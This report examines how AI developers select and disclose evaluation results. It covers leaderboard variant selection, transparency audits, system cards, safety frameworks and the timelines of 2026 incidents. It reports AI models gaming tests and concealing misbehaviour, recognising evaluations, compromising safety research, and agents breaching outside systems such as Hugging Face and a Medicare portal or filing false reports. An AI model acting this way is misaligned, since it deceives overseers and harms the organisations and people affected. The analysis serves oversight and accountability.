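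In a standard statistical test, a lead counts as significant if two equally good models would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With ten independent tries, the chance of getting at least one such lead by luck is 40%, and with 27 it is 75%. Variants of the same model are not independent, though, because they tend to get the same questions wrong, so an extra variant that behaves almost exactly like the others adds almost no chance of a lucky score. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen consider, 27 related variants need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

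They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. They examined 394 cases in which a model ranked just above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead failed the standard test even before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

The third-placed model's lead passed the standard test, but would no longer be supported if the developer had tried as few as three variants. In Yang and Chen's main calculation, which used measured levels of similarity, the top model's lead of 2.6 standard errors could withstand 13 to 17 hidden variants. When they allowed for more uncertainty in the inputs, one of these estimates fell to eight. A few leads could withstand more. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.0 standard errors withstood 27 hidden variants under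 every method they tried.

These results don't show that developers on this leaderboard hid any variants. Yang and Chen took the figure of 27 from Meta's testing on Chatbot Arena. A lead that fails the test may also reflect a real but small advantage. The test result depends on how similar the hidden variants were, which an outsider cannot observe. Even for a family of five models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the correlation between scores was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects as the random sample. Their method also doesn't cover a developer that uses each benchmark score to design its next variant.

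Hidden selection is a secondary problem for most of these rankings, because the leads were too small to mean much even if each developer had tested only one model. A company can therefore mislead people without hiding any tests, by announcing its rank and leaving out the margin of error. To address hidden selection, Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers to say how many candidate models they tested and to provide evidence that they fixed the list of candidates before seeing any scores. Retesting the winning model on new data would also work.

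### One set of tests, three headline figures

After the tests are over, the choice of scoring rule can still change the headline result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before publishing its findings in June 2026. It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model broke the rules of the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

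| How METR counted rule-breaking attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The estimates range from 11.3 to 270 hours, so the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. A company could use the same tests to reassure a regulator with the lowest estimate and impress an investor with the highest.

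A customer who wants a task done properly has good reason to count rule-breaking as failure. But someone worried about dangerous abilities may care that the model could find a way round the rules, and a failure scored this way does not show that it was unable to do the task honestly. Leaving out these attempts avoids having to score them, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The 95% intervals reflect uncertainty within each scoring rule but not the choice between them.

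METR published all three estimates but considered none of them robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on results that the developer chose. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different test set-up might have produced different estimates.

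### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test misleading even if the developer designed it well and published every result. METR observed substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents in which the model tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR did not publish figures for how often the model recognised tests or how much this changed its behaviour, so the size of the problem cannot be judged from its observations.

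Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some harmful tendency, and that a test reveals the tendency 80% of the time when it exists. If the test never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has the tendency from 20% to about 5%. Now suppose a model with the tendency recognises three-quarters of tests and behaves well in those. The test will then reveal the tendency only 20% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 17%. The developer has reported the clean result honestly in both cases, but it provides little reassurance in the second.

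Repeating a test helps if the model only sometimes recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises that type of test every time, a hundred clean results are no more informative than one. Readers of a system card therefore need to know how the developer checked for evaluation awareness, as well as how many tests it ran.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly easy to see. OpenAI had detected it, reported it to METR and avoided training the model in a way that would encourage it to hide its reasoning. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. This is not very strong evidence, because overt misconduct is the easiest kind to catch. METR warned that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It argued that ruling this out requires deep access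 to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation lacks.

### From capability rankings to safety tests

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer may want a low score, and can get one just as easily by choosing which result to report. The lowest of ten independent, equally precise measurements of the same capability will be about 1.5 standard errors below the true value on average. Suppose a model can complete 20% of the tasks in a category of cyberattack. If a developer tests ten equally capable versions, each on a fresh sample of 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is 4 percentage points and the lowest score will be about 14% on average. If the developer's policy requires extra safeguards at 15%, publishing only the lowest score would make the model appear to be below the threshold.

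Choosing the safest of ten different versions can be a real improvement, just as choosing the best Arena variant can be. It would be much more misleading for a developer to test one version in ten ways and report only the lowest score, because an attacker can use whichever method works best. Weak prompts or a short time limit would also lower the score, and because this effect isn't due to chance, repeating the same weak test would seem to confirm the result.

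On Chatbot Arena, votes from new visitors gradually correct a lucky score. Dangerous-capability evaluations have no such public data, so a misleading score may go uncorrected until an outside evaluator repeats the test or someone misuses the model. Requiring developers to report their highest score would err on the side of caution, but would also give them a reason to try fewer ways of drawing out dangerous behaviour.

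Neither Singh and colleagues nor Yang and Chen measured this kind of selection in safety tests, and Jin and colleagues did not study how people interpret AI risk. An experiment could give regulators a selected set of real safety results and tell only some of the regulators how many tests the developer had run. Comparing both groups' estimates of the danger with those of people who saw every result would show whether knowing the number of tests makes readers sceptical enough. To measure the effect of evaluation awareness, researchers would need to compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary use, and they would usually need the developer's permission to see records of ordinary use.

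## Audits of what companies publish about safety

Readers of a system card usually cannot tell whether the developer picked a favourable result, but they can see when a type of result is missing. Auditors have therefore mostly counted omissions. They list what a developer could disclose, then check whether each item appears in what it has published. A developer may have run a test without reporting it, so these audits measure only what the public can find out.

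### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies build products on. Each company can earn up to 100 points for disclosing how it built its main model, what the model can do, what risks it carries and how people use it. For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

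Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

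The two averages exaggerate the decline, partly because the researchers changed the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that they added new indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points. Rescoring the 2024 documents under the 2025 rules would show how much these changes affected the scores.

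The mix of companies also changed. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, scored 21.5 on average, and without them the 2025 average is about 49. Of the nine companies that appeared in both years, IBM and Writer gained points and the other seven lost points, but only OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37) lost ten or more. The average for these nine therefore fell by at most about 10 points, compared with 17 for the whole index.

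The 2024 average was also high because companies wrote reports for the index that year, in which they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of these earned a point, the average without them would have been about 41, much the same as in 2025. The new disclosures were real, so asking companies questions and publishing their scores evidently got some of them to reveal more. But in 2025 only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Some of the fall in the average may therefore come from companies declining to answer rather than removing information they used to publish.

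This could partly explain Mistral's drop in score, since it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. However, Anthropic also stopped and lost only five points, while Meta submitted a report in 2025 and lost 29. Some companies clearly did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though it remained among the top three scorers.

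Many of the points on this index are for disclosing things like data sources and energy use, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company hides dangers. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but often give little detail about their methods. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This overlap matters because a model that was trained on the test questions can score well from memory.

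The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. One possible reason is that business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract, so they resemble Grossman's sceptical buyers more than users of a free chatbot do. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. There appears to be no 2026 edition, so the index does not yet cover the models released this year.

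### Agents without their own safety reports

Many companies now sell agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing, shopping or writing code. The AI Agent Index, led by Leon Staufer at Cambridge, examined 30 prominent agents using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party testing data for 23, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

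Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers of other agents often rely on a system card for the underlying model. Staufer argues that this is not enough, because important behaviour comes from the agent's planning, tools and memory. For example, an agent with access to a payment card can buy things that the underlying model could not buy by only writing text.

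The researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 entries in the index, or about 15%. Safety-related entries were blank much more often, at 64% for agents that operate a web browser and 43% for chat agents. Staufer calls the contrast between what developers reveal about capabilities and about safety "a weaker form of safety washing". But the index counts a little-used business agent the same as ChatGPT Agent, so the share of agents without safety results may be quite different from the share of users whose agents lack them. All four agents with system cards came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

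### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A system card is less useful if it describes a different version of the model from the one people are using. Developers often change their products after release, for instance by retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions or adjusting the filters that block dangerous requests. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked whether outsiders could match published safety tests to the version in use at nine companies that sell access to their own models:

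| What the company did | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Published numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compared safety results between versions | 6 |
| Flagged safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Named the exact version it tested | 1, in part |
| Let outsiders confirm that the version in use was the one it tested | 0 |

OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for several variants and calls the tested systems "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers could request a fixed version dated 7 August 2025, but OpenAI did not say whether the scores came from that version. Names can also stay the same while the model changes. Over 19 months, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases.

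Anthropic came closest to linking its test results to the model it released. It said it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but for some dangers it reported the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Readers cannot link such a score to the released model, but the score is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it.

Abraham and Bucknall found no evidence that any company had tested one model and secretly sold another, but they also found that outsiders would have no reliable way of knowing. They argue that this is a choice, because Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already labels each version with a code computed from its contents. An evaluator can record the code and check later that the version is the same. This would be harder for a chatbot whose filters and instructions change often, but a company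 could still publish a dated list of the changes.

Independent testing could partly make up for the missing link, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict or might restrict it. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. The other five forbid using their services to build competing products. A company could try to apply that ban to a rival's tests, though probably less easily to an academic's. One person did all the scoring for *Silent Updates*, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the companies independently.

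### What a reader would need to check one claim

In its April 2025 report on the model o3, OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. One piece of evidence was the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at this than o1.

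*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) explains why that conclusion was probably wrong. OpenAI had used a version of the test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The models' scores on the easier version may have been close to the highest it could usefully measure, which would have hidden the improvement.

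OpenAI did not conceal the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. But a reader would have needed to know that a harder version existed and that the choice of format could affect the comparison. OpenAI had changed another test in the same report, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions and explained the change clearly.

The reader would also need to know how many questions the test had. Assuming the two models' errors are independent, the nine-point gap in SecureBio's results would be about 1.3 standard errors with 100 questions, which could easily be chance, and about 2.3 with 300, which would make a real improvement much more likely. Google gave margins of error for its own results on a version of this test, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

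A score of 44% also means little without a comparison, since it would put the model far behind trained virologists if they scored 80% on the same questions, but well ahead if they scored 20%. OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores for this test, while Google did not. The human scores that Reed and colleagues use come from the harder version of the test, so comparing them with a model's score on the easier version would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

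The reader would also have to know how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model. This is called elicitation, and includes the instructions the model received, the tools it could use, how many attempts it had and whether its safeguards were on.

Most importantly, the reader would need to know what score would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. If OpenAI had said in advance that 50% on the harder version would be a serious warning, anyone could compare that with the 44% SecureBio found. Without such a threshold, 44%, 59% and perhaps 75% could all count as "on the cusp". None of the three companies in the study stated concretely what result would have proved it wrong.

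### How often reports include these details

Reed and colleagues applied a checklist called STREAM to every chemical and biological benchmark in OpenAI's o3 report, Anthropic's Claude 4 report and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one company on at least one test. But the best-documented test in Google's report fully or partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in Anthropic's met 11 of 23. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk.

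Google could improve its reports a good deal just by copying its competitors, and they could report margins of error as Google does. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it might rival experts. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's chart, the model outperformed experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

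All three companies failed the same seven criteria. For instance, none published an example question from its tests. Anthropic described one private test only as 33 questions on biological weapons and how to turn a biological agent into one. A reader cannot tell whether such questions ask for facts anyone could look up or for practical judgement that few people have. A company could publish one question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI has done elsewhere. Under the checklist, a company that withholds details for security reasons can still get credit by having a third party vouch for them.

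Two of the three researchers usually scored each test separately, and then all three discussed the disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment. McCaslin had helped to create the checklist, which did not exist when the companies wrote their reports. The researchers chose three of the most detailed reports available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little on these dangers to be worth comparing.

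### Whether the results support the conclusions

A report could meet every criterion on a checklist and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined whether the results in reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified the companies' claims.

OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3, which scored near the ceiling on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. Stein-Perlman thought these results, if anything, suggested dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise. OpenAI also said its models did not succeed often enough in professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, but it did not say what success rate would be. One of its systems, Deep Research, solved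 70% of the challenges.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for bioweapons risk, but mostly did not explain what its thresholds for individual tests meant or which tests mattered most to the decision. It had said of an earlier model that a set of laboratory-skills questions had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. It did not repeat this warning for Claude 4, and said only that its models were below the threshold.

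These are good reasons to doubt the companies' explanations, but weaker evidence that the conclusions were wrong. Answering questions about virology is different from growing a virus, and a company might reasonably believe that a model that answers such questions well would give limited help to a novice in a laboratory. It would then need to say so and give its evidence. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's hacking results were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, even though the company did not state its thresholds.

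His other complaint was that companies don't test their models hard enough. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, based on one attempt per task, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A change this large is not surprising, because a model that succeeds 15% of the time on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts 80% of the time. Allowing several attempts measures danger more fairly if an attacker can tell which one worked, but not if a failed attempt would alert the victim.

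On part of another AI research test, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic ran it and 0.51 when METR had run it earlier. Anthropic warned readers that the scores were not directly comparable, but did not say why. Meta's testing was worse. When other researchers repeated some of its hacking tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman does not think Meta's model was dangerous, so Meta's conclusion may have been right even though its testing could not support it.

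AI Lab Watch acknowledges that it cherry-picked these examples, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that reported scores can be far too low, but not how often this happens. Practice has probably improved since then. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, praised Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and misaligned behaviour.

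### Results before and after safeguards

According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), most companies reported only pre-mitigation or only post-mitigation results. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic gave pre-mitigation results for Claude 3 and 3.5, using "low-refusal" versions that it did not clearly define. Google gave only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation at all for R1. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" for malicious users of Llama 3.1, and reported little else.

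To show why both kinds of result matter, the researchers ran their own tests. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of these requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the chemistry scores would think the two models equally risky. The compliance rates alone might lead a reader to conclude that o1 was harmless and overlook what it could do if someone stole the model and removed its safeguards.

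Bowen and colleagues didn't have access to models without safeguards, so they used questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They measured how often a model complied, not how often its help would have worked. They describe the exercise as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation.

Their survey of companies' reports is now mainly of historical interest, and parts of it were already out of date when the article was published in July 2025. It said that OpenAI had yet to release a system card for o3, but OpenAI had done so in April. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Abraham and Bucknall examined in 2026, included results from versions without safeguards.

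### Bad news under a reassuring headline

Newer system cards can be hundreds of pages long, so a company can disclose a worrying result where few people will notice it. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the documentation understated how serious some of the results were.

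According to the card, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks by working against attempts to test it. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The model also handled self-harm risks less well. Anthropic reported all of this, but in Simula's view it did so quietly and under a reassuring headline.

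A company that wanted to hide these results could have left them out, so an overly reassuring summary is a milder failing than withholding. It can still mislead people who read nothing else. The seriousness of the finding about safety research also depends on the underlying rates, but Simula's article gives only the ratio. A sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Whether a headline is too reassuring is partly subjective, but an auditor could judge it more objectively by listing every result that got worse and checking how many appear in the summary.

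Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because those results depended on Anthropic's internal test systems, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar problems in OpenAI's and Google's cards. Of the three companies, it considered Anthropic the most informative about comparisons with competitors and about test questions that had leaked into training data, but said Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about these leaks.

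Simula also criticized a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Customers, and outside evaluators who had not read the card, could mistake the restriction for a limit of the model's ability. Anthropic probably refers to this safeguard in a revision note to its *System Card* (2026). Two days after publication, the company noted that the original card had described the initial version of its safeguards for the development of frontier language models. The note also lists several smaller corrections, such as figures labeled with the wrong model's name. Such a list lets readers see what changed, which they could not do if the company simply replaced the file.

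Anthropic has also openly reported becoming less confident. In the card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributed one of its judgements to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Late and missing reports

A model card is most useful before people start to rely on a model. Google released its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 only after a significant delay, according to Stanford HAI, and British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments to publish them. Until the card came out, the public could use Gemini 2.5 but could not read the safety results. Google had presumably finished at least some of the tests by the time it released the model, since companies test models before release to decide whether to release them.

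Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4, but it did publish a model card. Abraham and Bucknall note that the card included results on cyberattacks, weapons and child safety. Whether an auditor counts a company's documentation as missing therefore depends on which document they look for. A technical report usually says more about how the company built the model, but the safety results may be in the model card.

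These cases show that large companies have published late or incompletely, but not how common this is. A simple way to find out would be to compare the release date of every major model with the date of its first safety report. An auditor would have to decide whether a model counts as released when the company offers an experimental version or only when it announces the finished product. The auditor would also need to save the first version of each report, to detect when a company publishes a few pages on time and adds the important results later.

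### Models used inside the company

A company that publishes a system card at every release may still say little about the models its own staff use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* examines models that do privileged work, such as writing training code, producing training data or testing other models. An error or hidden flaw in such a model could affect the systems it helps to build. Californian and EU rules require some reporting on internal use but do not specify what companies should disclose or publish.

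The paper proposes that companies say how their internal models compare with public ones on tests of AI research, whether the internal models typically work without human steering for minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would also say what share of their computing power for running models goes to internal ones, which uses they prohibit, how many employees have access, and whether they have checked if a model can fool the systems that monitor it.

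Companies already publish some information about how they use their models internally and what those models can do. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex models. Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development, and reported an average fourfold increase in productivity from a preview version. It also published test results for Mythos, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing the model. But outsiders cannot learn from a productivity figure how much of the model's work anyone checked.

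The paper takes seriously companies' objections that revealing how much computing power goes to internal models could expose their strategy, and that details of monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. It recommends publishing broad summaries, delaying the release of sensitive facts and giving the rest to regulators or auditors in confidence. It also suggests updating benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The paper accepts that these measures would not fully protect a company whose practices would alarm a regulator, but argues that it is better to find such problems before they cause an incident.

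This is a proposal, not an audit, so it does not show how many companies could already answer these questions, but an auditor could use the list to find out. The auditor would also have to ask whether a company had given full answers to a regulator, because counting only public answers would be unfair to a company that had.

### Promises to inform governments

A company can word its promise to warn a government about a dangerous model so that it can still choose not to. The research group SaferAI scored 12 companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. A framework that combined the best provisions of all 12 would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot by adopting commitments their competitors have already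 made.

One criterion covered sharing information with governments and other companies. The scores ranged widely:

| Company | What its framework promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To notify a US government body if a model needs more than its ASL-2 level of protection | 90% |
| G42 | To give the government of the United Arab Emirates more detailed information | 90% |
| Amazon | To share information on threats with government agencies and other developers | 75% |
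| Google DeepMind | To "aim" to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model crosses a danger threshold and poses a material risk to public safety | 50% |
| OpenAI | To work with government and industry bodies, without saying what it would share | 10% |

Google DeepMind's wording lets the company decide whether the risk is material, which authority is appropriate and whether to follow through on its aim. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. Anthropic replaced its framework while SaferAI was completing its study, so the table may not reflect Anthropic's current promise.

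Companies can also weaken their published commitments. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain circumstances. By August, its framework said only "we may notify". SaferAI found no clear justification for the change. It notes that a company might weaken its public wording without changing what it does, for instance to avoid liability for a missed deadline. Even so, the new wording leaves outsiders with little basis for accusing xAI of breaking its commitment. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long explanation when it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

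A company may also do more than it has promised. SaferAI noted that OpenAI had not committed to alerting outsiders if a model reached the "Critical" threshold, yet in August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but regulators cannot rely on a warning that the company was free not to give. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities whenever a model crosses a risk threshold.

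The institute's own index covers a wider range of practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. But the information-sharing grades measure more than openness, because they also depend on whether a company answered the institute's survey, what position it took on AI regulation and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

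Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so the reviewers judged them only on public information. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that, like Mistral, let anyone download their models. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models independently. Outsiders can test a downloaded model themselves, but they cannot learn from the download which dangers Mistral tested for before release, or what it found.

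## How long the 2026 incidents took to be disclosed

Audits show what companies have left out of their reports, but not how long the companies had known it. Outsiders can sometimes work out how long a company had known about an incident, because victims, police forces and governments keep their own dated records.

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers admitted that during training or testing their models had broken into other organisations' systems or sent them false information. Dates below are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

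| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Affected party told | Government told | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Detected the attack itself | EU, before the news was public; date unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
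| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one not reached until later | EU, before the news was public; date unknown | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Anthropic model breaches other systems | January | August | Unknown date | Unknown | September, by Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | After nearly two months, when a newspaper asked |
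| Meta incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Months after the event |
| Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | 19 in August 2025 or August 2026, one in May 2026 | Unknown | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October, by Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October (police) | 9 October, by the police and Anthropic |

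### Who spoke first

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected and stopped the July attack itself, according to Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company realised on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI announced this the next day.

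The public therefore had the main facts within ten days of the start of the attack, although the full technical report did not come out until 26 August. OpenAI also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, so an early report may not give a regulator what it needs.

By the time OpenAI spoke, it had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face, the victim, had already publicly disclosed the attack and was reconstructing it. This fits Jung and Kwon's prediction that managers disclose more when outsiders learn the bad news independently. But one case can't show whether OpenAI would have been just as prompt if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

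Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's announcement had prompted it to look for similar incidents. It began searching on 23 July, had found three by the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates that incident to January, so the public waited at least seven months to hear of it.

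Fischer and Presta write that Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab, and that Google did not tell the public until nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. It is unclear when those two months began. Google may also have told the three companies privately long before, in which case only the public disclosure was late. The timing of Meta's disclosure is even less clear. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* mentions only that Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported incidents "months after the fact".

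In October, Anthropic published a further set of less serious incidents, most of which it had found by widening the review it began in July. It had contacted the US government and the Philadelphia police beforehand. The police issued their own statement on 9 October, before Anthropic published its report, according to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*. The website's spam filter had stopped the model's false tip before it reached an investigator.

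Accounts conflict on when the AI filed the 20 visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which relies on other press reports, dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. The department learned of the 19 applications more than 13 months after they were filed if the official is right, or between five and ten weeks after if HuffPost is. PJ Media's dates seem somewhat more likely to be correct because they come from the department that received the forms, although the outlet is partisan.

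Hugging Face's discovery of the attack prompted OpenAI to search its own records, and that is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's search. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the public might still not know about most of the incidents in the table.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. Early on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The model retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI and the Australian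 government have said it did not get anyone's medical records.

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The company told Services Australia on 10 September.

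In Australian time, the breach happened on 19 June and the email is dated 10 September, a delay of 83 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the breach's US date, 18 June, which would make the delay 84 days.

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The email offered a briefing and disclosed that an OpenAI model had read internal files, but it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon. Staff began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday, 15 September.

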